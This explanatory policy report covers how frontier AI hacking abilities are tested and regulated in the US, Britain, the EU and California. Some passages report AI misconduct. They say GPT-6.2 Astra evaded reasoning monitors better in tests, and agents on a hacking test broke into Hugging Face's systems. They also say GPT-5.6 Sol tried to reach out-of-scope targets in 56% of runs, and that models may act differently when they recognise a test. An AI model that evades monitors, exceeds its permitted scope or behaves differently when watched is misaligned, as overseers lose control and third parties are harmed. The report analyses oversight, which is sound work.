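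For the public release, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests more often and applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky. It also added a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and can stop the model if it appears to be acting without permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring takes significant computing power.

Some protections weakened with the next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But OpenAI also found that both new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted what they would refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz sees no plan at OpenAI to fix this and expects such monitors to lose most of their value where they matter most, though they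 can still catch some attempts at sabotage. A regulator should therefore have the safeguards retested for every new version.

### What outsiders could check

Releasing a Critical model depends on judging first whether it has reached the threshold and then whether its safeguards are good enough. AISI's test provided independent evidence on the first judgement. The results agree with OpenAI's ratings, since both Astra models, rated Critical, took over Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, did not. But AISI published no results for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI also rated Critical.

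AISI's test could not support the second judgement, because AISI ran it with the cyber safeguards off. For GPT-6 Astra, four private firms searched for jailbreaks with more information than ordinary users get, and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own staff, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then took steps against them. This makes the outside firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak less reassuring. OpenAI's full report on the safeguards is confidential, because some of the details could help attackers.

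A biology test shows how outsiders can improve safeguards before a launch. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, gained access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and issued its final report on 13 November, four days before the release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It found that an early version rarely refused a dangerous type of request when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. With all the safeguards on, the model had refused throughout.

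AISI's four days of testing also ended four days before the launch. The testing was long enough to show what the model could do on one network, but the schedule left little time to investigate an unexpected result, especially since a typical run took more than 15 hours.

### Choosing what happens next

Once a model crosses a threshold, the main options are to give defenders access first, strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or keep the model's parameters private. OpenAI did all four to some extent with GPT-6 Astra.

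#### Staged access for defenders

OpenAI offers cyber defenders access through a programme called Daybreak. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the programme gained a second, higher tier in August. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through an access level called Daybreak Blue. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company as especially cautious because AI agents on a hacking test had earlier compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had staged a release before, when it first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

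Access level greatly affects what a user can do. The table shows the share of tasks GPT-6 Astra completed in OpenAI's tests.

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders need such exploits to find out which flaws to repair first. But if a criminal stole a Daybreak Blue account, refusals would no longer give much protection on these tasks. Some limits would remain, as the model fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced hacking. Checks on who gets an account and how people use it are therefore as important as the model's training. OpenAI lists compromised accounts as a threat.

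Staged access works best when defenders repair their systems quickly. If the lag AISI measured holds, an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. A software maker that spends the months before then repairing flaws gains a lot, but a hospital that never gets access and is slow to install updates gains very little. On 5 November, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model that trusted defenders can use to find and fix vulnerabilities. Governments could ask developers to include small hospitals and local authorities, or the security firms that serve them, in such programmes.

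#### Safeguards, delay and private parameters

Stronger safeguards let ordinary users keep most of a model's benefits, but they also block some legitimate work. OpenAI expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted long term. The table's results for ordinary access give an idea of how much a defender without special access loses.

A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to improve security, and held back some larger training runs until late August. Those delays had a purpose and ended when OpenAI had put the new rules in place. A fixed delay without such a purpose would postpone the model's benefits and might leave defenders no better prepared.

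The other measures depend on keeping the parameters private. OpenAI can change what a model refuses, close an account or withdraw the model as long as nobody else has a copy. Publishing the parameters of a model at the Critical level would leave defenders with only the preparations they had already made. That is a strong reason to require the most thorough tests before such a release, even though open-weight models also help defenders who cannot get or afford access to the best closed ones.

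These limits on public access do not remove the danger inside the company. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were running a test, and no outside attacker was using them. OpenAI later built a simulated version of that test with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A threshold that applied only at release would come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

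### When a company judges its own model

An obvious objection to these thresholds is that the company hoping to sell the model also decides whether it is safe to sell. The company chooses the tests, interprets words such as "many" and "hardened", and can revise the policy. Some jurisdictions now require developers to publish such policies, but the policies can still leave the decision to the developer.

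OpenAI replies that it wrote its framework in December 2023, well before its models came close to these levels, and that it brings in government bodies and outside firms to test its models. It also points to the work it paused and the releases it delayed as signs that the framework has real effects. Company judgement also has a practical argument in its favour, since the developer knows its model best and cannot publish every weakness in its safeguards.

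These are good reasons to involve the company, but not to give it the final decision. A public body could review the confidential safeguards report without publishing it. The company could also state before testing which results would mean that a model exceeds the threshold.

OpenAI's Critical ratings are fairly credible because they slow the company down, add expense and make its products somewhat less convenient for customers. But they also advertise how capable the models are, which gives the company some incentive to assign them. A rating just below the threshold deserves more suspicion, because the company avoids the extra safeguards and outsiders have less reason to look closely. Governments with few testers should spend part of their time on models rated just below the threshold. They should also test the safeguards of models above it, because that is where developers have the strongest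 commercial reason to conclude that their protections are good enough.

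## The United States: a classified test and a voluntary framework

The US government has a process for judging how dangerous a model's hacking ability is, but developers choose whether to take part. President Trump set up the process in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it generally can't create new duties for private companies unless a law already gives the president that power.

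### What section 3 of the order sets up

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing in section 3. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The procedure has four steps:

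1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks and compares the result with a threshold.
3. If the model is above the threshold, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

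The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is long enough for a serious test, since AISI and SecureBio each tested GPT-6.2 Astra in less time. But 30 days is the maximum and there is no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would also meet the terms.

The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials, but readers disagree about what the phrase covers. It most naturally refers to setting the threshold, given its place in the text. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, thinks the passage lets the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it means that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The NSA may well do all of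 these in practice, but a company that wanted to dispute a designation would first have to find out who made it.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This clause protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3, while section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

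### What the order leaves out

The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. It does not describe the threshold even in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is closer to OpenAI's "High" level or its "Critical" one.

The order also does not require anyone to publish results or tell the public that a model has received a designation. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

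The only consequence of a designation is access to the model. Besides the government's own early access, section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models for defence, where appropriate. This could be valuable because companies' early-access programmes can easily miss these organisations. But the developer does not have to strengthen its safeguards, delay the public release or keep the model's parameters private. It could give the government 30 days' access to an open-weight model, learn that the model is above the threshold, and still publish it. OpenAI's own policy imposes more duties for a Critical rating than the order does for a designation.

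The benchmarking process also measures only what a model can do. Section 3 does not mention tests of safeguards, although the government took its most forceful action against an AI model so far in response to a weakness in safeguards.

The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Funding is also uncertain because the order relies on existing budgets. The order creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but the Treasury made no specific request to fund it in 2027. If the clearinghouse cannot get flaws fixed, early access to a powerful model will help defenders much less.

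### What is known about the framework

The agencies roughly met their 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). There was no sign of a release by early December.

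Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft, submitted edits in late July and reportedly attended a closed meeting at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) quotes a White House official who mentioned "many more" industry partners. Attending the meeting does not show that a company agreed to submit models, and there is no public list of companies that have agreed.

Anthropic has made the clearest public commitment. When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised that its staff would work alongside government testers. The promise on safeguards goes further than section 3, but Anthropic decides which models qualify.

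No agency or company is known to have announced that a particular model is covered. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, would be an obvious candidate. A hospital or bank that wants to know whether the US government considers the model dangerous has no official answer.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for almost three weeks

In June, before the framework existed, the government used an export-control directive to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The directive, which it received on 12 June, barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

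Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company later traced the directive to the Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak. In Anthropic's tests, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report. This is good evidence that this finding was minor, but it comes from the company that wanted access restored, and the government has not published its reasoning.

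Government testing is not known to have triggered the withdrawal. US officials, AISI and private firms had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic reports that nobody found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks. The classified benchmarking process was not due until August.

Testing played a part in the model's return. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than the old one. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed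 the change. Fable 5 was back on 1 July.

A finished classified benchmark would probably not have settled this dispute. Both sides already knew the underlying model was a powerful hacking tool, but they disagreed about how much of that ability a user could reach through a flaw in the safeguards. A regime meant to prevent such disputes needs a second threshold, for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in.

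Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem because they depend on who the user is. Read literally, the directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while blocking a French security researcher. Both lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart.

### Whether the system is licensing in practice

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general launch.

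Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees these events as the start of a licensing system. His October article for the law and national security publication Lawfare calls it "de facto" licensing, meaning that companies need approval in practice even though no law requires it. His August piece for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, gives the full argument. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed voluntarily to the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do.

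The argument is persuasive for June and July. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The evidence for the months since then is much weaker. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite the model's Critical rating, and it is not publicly known whether anyone in government had to approve the release. The administration may be approving every major model, or it may have stepped in twice during an unusual month. Publishing the framework would help show which is true.

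Conner also says the export controls starkly contradict the order's clause on licensing. They do conflict with its spirit, but the Commerce Department acted under separate powers that the clause does not limit, so companies should not rely on the clause for protection.

In some ways the present arrangement is harder on companies than a formal licence would be. A licensing law would normally include written conditions, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked the administration for much of this, including which legal powers it would use, which officials would decide, and how a company could present technical evidence or seek reconsideration. They also asked how it would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fixable flaw and a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, a question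 central to the Fable 5 dispute.

The senators worry most that customers who cannot predict when an American model will disappear will switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they cite a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a test. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. The problem was real, but its direct cause was the developers' safeguards. The senators suspect that companies are making those safeguards too strict because they fear the government, which is plausible but unproven.

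The risk of political favouritism is harder to dismiss. Conner points out that the administration could secretly accept one political party as a trusted partner and reject the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but without published criteria, such favouritism would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

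Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so there is apparently no complete ban. OpenAI may have needed permission, though, and a British official should not assume that such access will continue.

### What should stay secret

The main argument for a secret test is that it avoids contamination, which may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did much worse on OpenAI's set of newer flaws than on the public ExploitBench. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Max Fenkell of Scale AI, who argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The evidence supports his argument, although Scale profits from it because the company builds tests for governments.

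Secrecy also keeps useful material away from attackers. A realistic exploit task may contain a flaw that many organisations have not yet fixed, and a detailed record of a successful attack could serve as instructions. Publishing a precise threshold would also let a developer tune its model to score just below it.

However, outsiders cannot check, contest or reuse a test they have never seen. Errors are common even in careful work, and outsiders know about AISI's set-up mistake on Zero Energy and Irregular's unreliable difficulty ratings only because the testers published them. If the NSA makes a similar mistake, a company could receive a designation because of it and have no way to find out. A company just below the threshold also cannot tell how soon it should start building stronger safeguards.

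Secrecy also favours large companies, because a small developer cannot prepare for rules that only its biggest competitors have read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

These arguments apply with different force to different parts of the regime. The table gives one judgement of how to divide them.

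| Part of the regime | Best reason to keep it secret | What secrecy costs | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Models could train on them, and attackers could use them | Outsiders cannot find faulty tasks | Secret, with checks by cleared outsiders |
| Token budgets, number of attempts, state of safeguards | Weak, if the description is general | Nobody can tell what a result means | Public |
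| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Developers cannot prepare, and Congress cannot judge it | A public description in words, with exact scores secret |
| Designation of a named model | It would tell attackers which model to seek | Customers and defenders get no warning | Public, after defenders have had time to prepare |
| Rules of the framework | None that is obvious, since it is unclassified | Small developers are at a disadvantage | Public |

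AISI already works in much this way, and OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical but keeps its internal tests private. Neither practice seems to have ruined the tests, so the US government would need a specific reason to keep everything secret.

Classification does not fully protect the tasks either, because a developer may be able to record any test that runs on its servers. If the NSA uses government machines instead, it needs a copy of the model's parameters. The order requires protection for developers' secrets, but the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

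### CAISI's open work and the NSA's classified work

CAISI, the government's best-known public testing body, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*. FedScoop called it "recently renamed" on 28 October. It began as the AI Safety Institute, so documents about it use three names. The Kimi K3 assessment of July uses CAISI.

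The centre is still part of NIST. It is industry's main government contact for testing commercial models, and it helps companies develop voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with them. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers can therefore have their models tested by the government without using the new framework.

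The order gives the centre only a small role, and Section 3 does not name it. The lead agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, but the director of the NSA makes the final determination. The NSA has more experience of real attacks and can use classified intelligence about what foreign hackers do. The centre is better placed to work with academics and small companies, and to explain results in public.

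It is unclear how much the administration wants CAISI to explain. In a letter of 26 June, Budd cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. If CAISI did stop, the halt was short or incomplete, because in July it published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. An earlier head had lost the post after four days.

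The centre still works openly on testing methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift. The guide could make later studies easier to compare, and the NSA could also use it.

It is not publicly known whether the centre and the NSA share tasks or results. They could help each other without revealing any classified tasks. For example, if both tested the same ten models, the government could publish the range of scores on the centre's public tests that roughly matches the classified threshold. Developers could then run the public tests themselves to see whether a model may be near that threshold. The range would need regular updates, because public tests soon become too easy.

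### Proposals for changing the system

Some proposed changes would not need a new law. Budd asks the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, where possible, publish its research. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes two additions to the framework.

The federation first proposes that outside experts check the classified tests. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do long-term work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal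 agencies would still make the final decision.

This would largely solve the problem of a test that nobody can check, while keeping the tasks secret. But the assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would select them and already employs them under contract. They would be good at finding faulty tasks, but perhaps less willing to argue that the threshold itself is wrong. The government could reduce this problem by including at least one assessor that another department funds.

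The federation's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualifies for early access and, if not, what it would need to change. Public criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. This proposal costs little and reveals nothing about the tests, so it would be a good place to start.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, suggested in May that the government buy AI only from developers whose models have completed a pre-release evaluation and received approval. Developers that skipped or failed the voluntary test would then lose government sales, but the rule would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government, such as a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download.

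The bipartisan letter that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent in October goes further, calling for mandatory federal standards and independent testing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they sent it to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs a White House task force on "super intelligence". Johnson reports that the senators also want agencies to test whether models can escape from a closed test environment. The classified benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, but it isn't publicly known whether they cover escape. They should, given the incidents in which models under test broke into real companies' systems.

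A week earlier, Cantwell had published six principles for a law. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a testing role for the federal government, and Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, reports that the testing would be continuous. This would address a weakness of the 30-day window, which covers a model only before its release. A month later, the developer may change the safeguards, or outsiders may build better agent software around the model. Continuous testing would cost more, and the government would need many more testers.

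A mandatory system would also need a secure legal basis for the bodies that run it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* describes the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorise CAISI in law. That would make it harder for an administration to close the centre or change its purpose.

Anthropic supports a law too. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it discloses the decision and the courts can review it. They agree on this even though Anthropic would have to obey such a law and Conner worries about giving the president too much power. A power to restrict models until a fixed date would suit hacking tests well, because the government could act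 on early evidence and would then have to confirm the result or lift the restriction.

In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports asked the Senate to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards and require independent audits. It also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, because it fears Congress will replace strong state laws with weaker national rules.

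## Britain, the European Union and US states: what the rules do with test results

Under Executive Order 14409, the US government tests only the models that developers volunteer. Britain also relies on developers to volunteer their models, but publishes far more about its tests. The European Union can demand access to a model and fine its developer, but leaves most of the testing and the choice of thresholds to the companies. California requires large developers to publish safety rules and follow them, and New York will have similar requirements from January 2027.

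### Britain: testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. It has no regulatory role and relies on companies agreeing to supply their models. In April, a minister said AISI had tested more than 30 models, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has also made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

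No British law entitles AISI to demand a model or to stop a release. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

The voluntary system has worked better than one might expect. For example, before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave AISI a version with the cyber safeguards off. A company that handed over a model only because the law required it might give the testers less help. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement at any time, and is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result.

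The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, raised a second problem in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute found no connection between AISI's work and regulatory action, which means that even a perfect test would not oblige anyone to act. The group wants a regulator that can compel access, set conditions for public release and step in when it identifies harm.

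Ministers have defended the present system by arguing that Britain should regulate most AI at the point of use. This is sensible for many products. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, a health regulator can set rules for the hospital. The approach suits hacking badly because the user who matters most is a criminal who ignores regulators, so the developer is often the only party a rule could reach before an attack.

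### Where plans for a British law stand

SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier response to Parliament in which the government promised more. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and would give AISI a statutory footing. However, it said the statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so the change might not have let AISI demand anything from them.

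In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister restated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In August 2026, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Britain had still not announced mandatory testing before release.

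Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has also proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers supported the ban and that the government rejected it. A ban is a much bigger step than a duty to submit a model for a hacking test, so the rejection is weak evidence of whether the government would accept such a duty.

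On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for an international agreement on AI, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggests that these experts might work inside the AI companies. That would go further than a test shortly before release, because a model can do damage earlier, while only its developer is using it.

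For now, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. A law could let officials see such evidence while keeping it from the public.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

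The bill's duties fall on organisations that attackers might target, so a developer would take on no new duties if its model broke into a hardened network in a test. Still, if the reporting form included questions about whether the attacker appeared to use AI, and which model, the reports could help fill a gap in the evidence by letting officials start to compare test scores with real attacks. Central government may stay outside the rules, because ministers have promised only to review whether to include its services.

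Britain's Budget added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, none of which needs a new law. The money will improve the tests, but it doesn't give AISI the legal right to run them.

### What the December results led to

The one official consequence of the Zero Energy results in Britain was advice. On 1 December, the day AISI published the results, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a post by Peter Haigh telling organisations to respond. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the details.

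The NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It then set three priorities:

1. Disconnect from the internet whatever does not need it. Install security updates on the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and watch it continuously for signs of a break-in.
2. Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already be inside them.
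3. Strengthen everything else, for example with passkeys or a second login check, tested backups and practice in responding to an attack.

The National Cyber Security Centre judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of two sets of official standards: Cyber Essentials, which covers basic protections for any organisation, and the Cyber Assessment Framework, which is mainly for essential services. It also warned against reading the test results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

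The first priority, faster updates, is sound advice, because Google has found attackers who automatically turn published updates into exploits. An official who has to justify the cost should cite that finding or ExploitBench rather than Zero Energy, because the models in Zero Energy began with some access to the internal network.

Organisations can also ignore the advice. A bank with a large security team could probably install urgent updates within hours, but a school with one part-time technician could not, and may find it more realistic to disconnect a little-used server. Byrne's transcript shows why the government is worried. Burnham said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may reflect greater awareness, since victims are more likely to mention AI when it is widely discussed.

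### The European Union: strong powers and no common threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates developers directly. It has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The European Commission can also place a model trained with less computing power in the class. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, so a hacking test could help bring a model under the law. The Act does not name a benchmark or a score for this purpose, so the Commission would have to explain why a particular result was high enough.

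Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how a company can meet these duties. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks, including cyber offence. This risk covers models that make sophisticated attacks much easier for people with little skill, and models that greatly increase the damage an attack can do. Uplift trials and tests of autonomous agents are therefore both relevant.

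Under the code, each company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. Companies' thresholds for these tiers differ widely, so two developers could get the same result on the same cyber range, place it in different tiers and both comply.

The code is more demanding about testing conditions. Testers should try to bring out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, which rules out a tiny token budget or careless agent software. A company should normally use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

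Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

The AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It may do this when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

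If the evaluation raises serious concern, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request, or refuses access for an evaluation, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act's timetable, the duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, which would postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment but leave the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

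The EU rules let a developer release a model without waiting for approval, and the AI Office may begin to investigate only afterwards. A late decision can still work for a closed model because the company can switch off access. The AI Office also needs people who can use its power to evaluate models. Without tests comparable to AISI's, it would have to rely on the developer's figures or on outside experts.

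### California and New York: making companies keep their promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover a model trained with less computing power, even if the model is highly capable at hacking and does badly on a safety test.

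Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law does not name a hacking test or set a level of hacking ability at which a company must act.

The law does define the catastrophic risks that companies have to consider. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For hacking, the definition covers a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

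California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what tests have found. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, most people working with an AI agent found a weakness in the internal network, but the agent never found one alone. An attack by a person and an agent together would have meaningful human involvement, so a developer could argue that the result is irrelevant to catastrophic risk under that definition. The attack in which someone used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls would probably fall outside the definition too, because a person directed it and its damage was spread over many victims.

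The law's main strength is that it gives legal force to companies' own thresholds. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that releases a model without the stronger safeguards its published framework promises for models at that level. The attorney general can also sue a developer for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A developer can change its own threshold, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

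The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold. A company deciding whether to delay a valuable product would probably worry more about the publicity.

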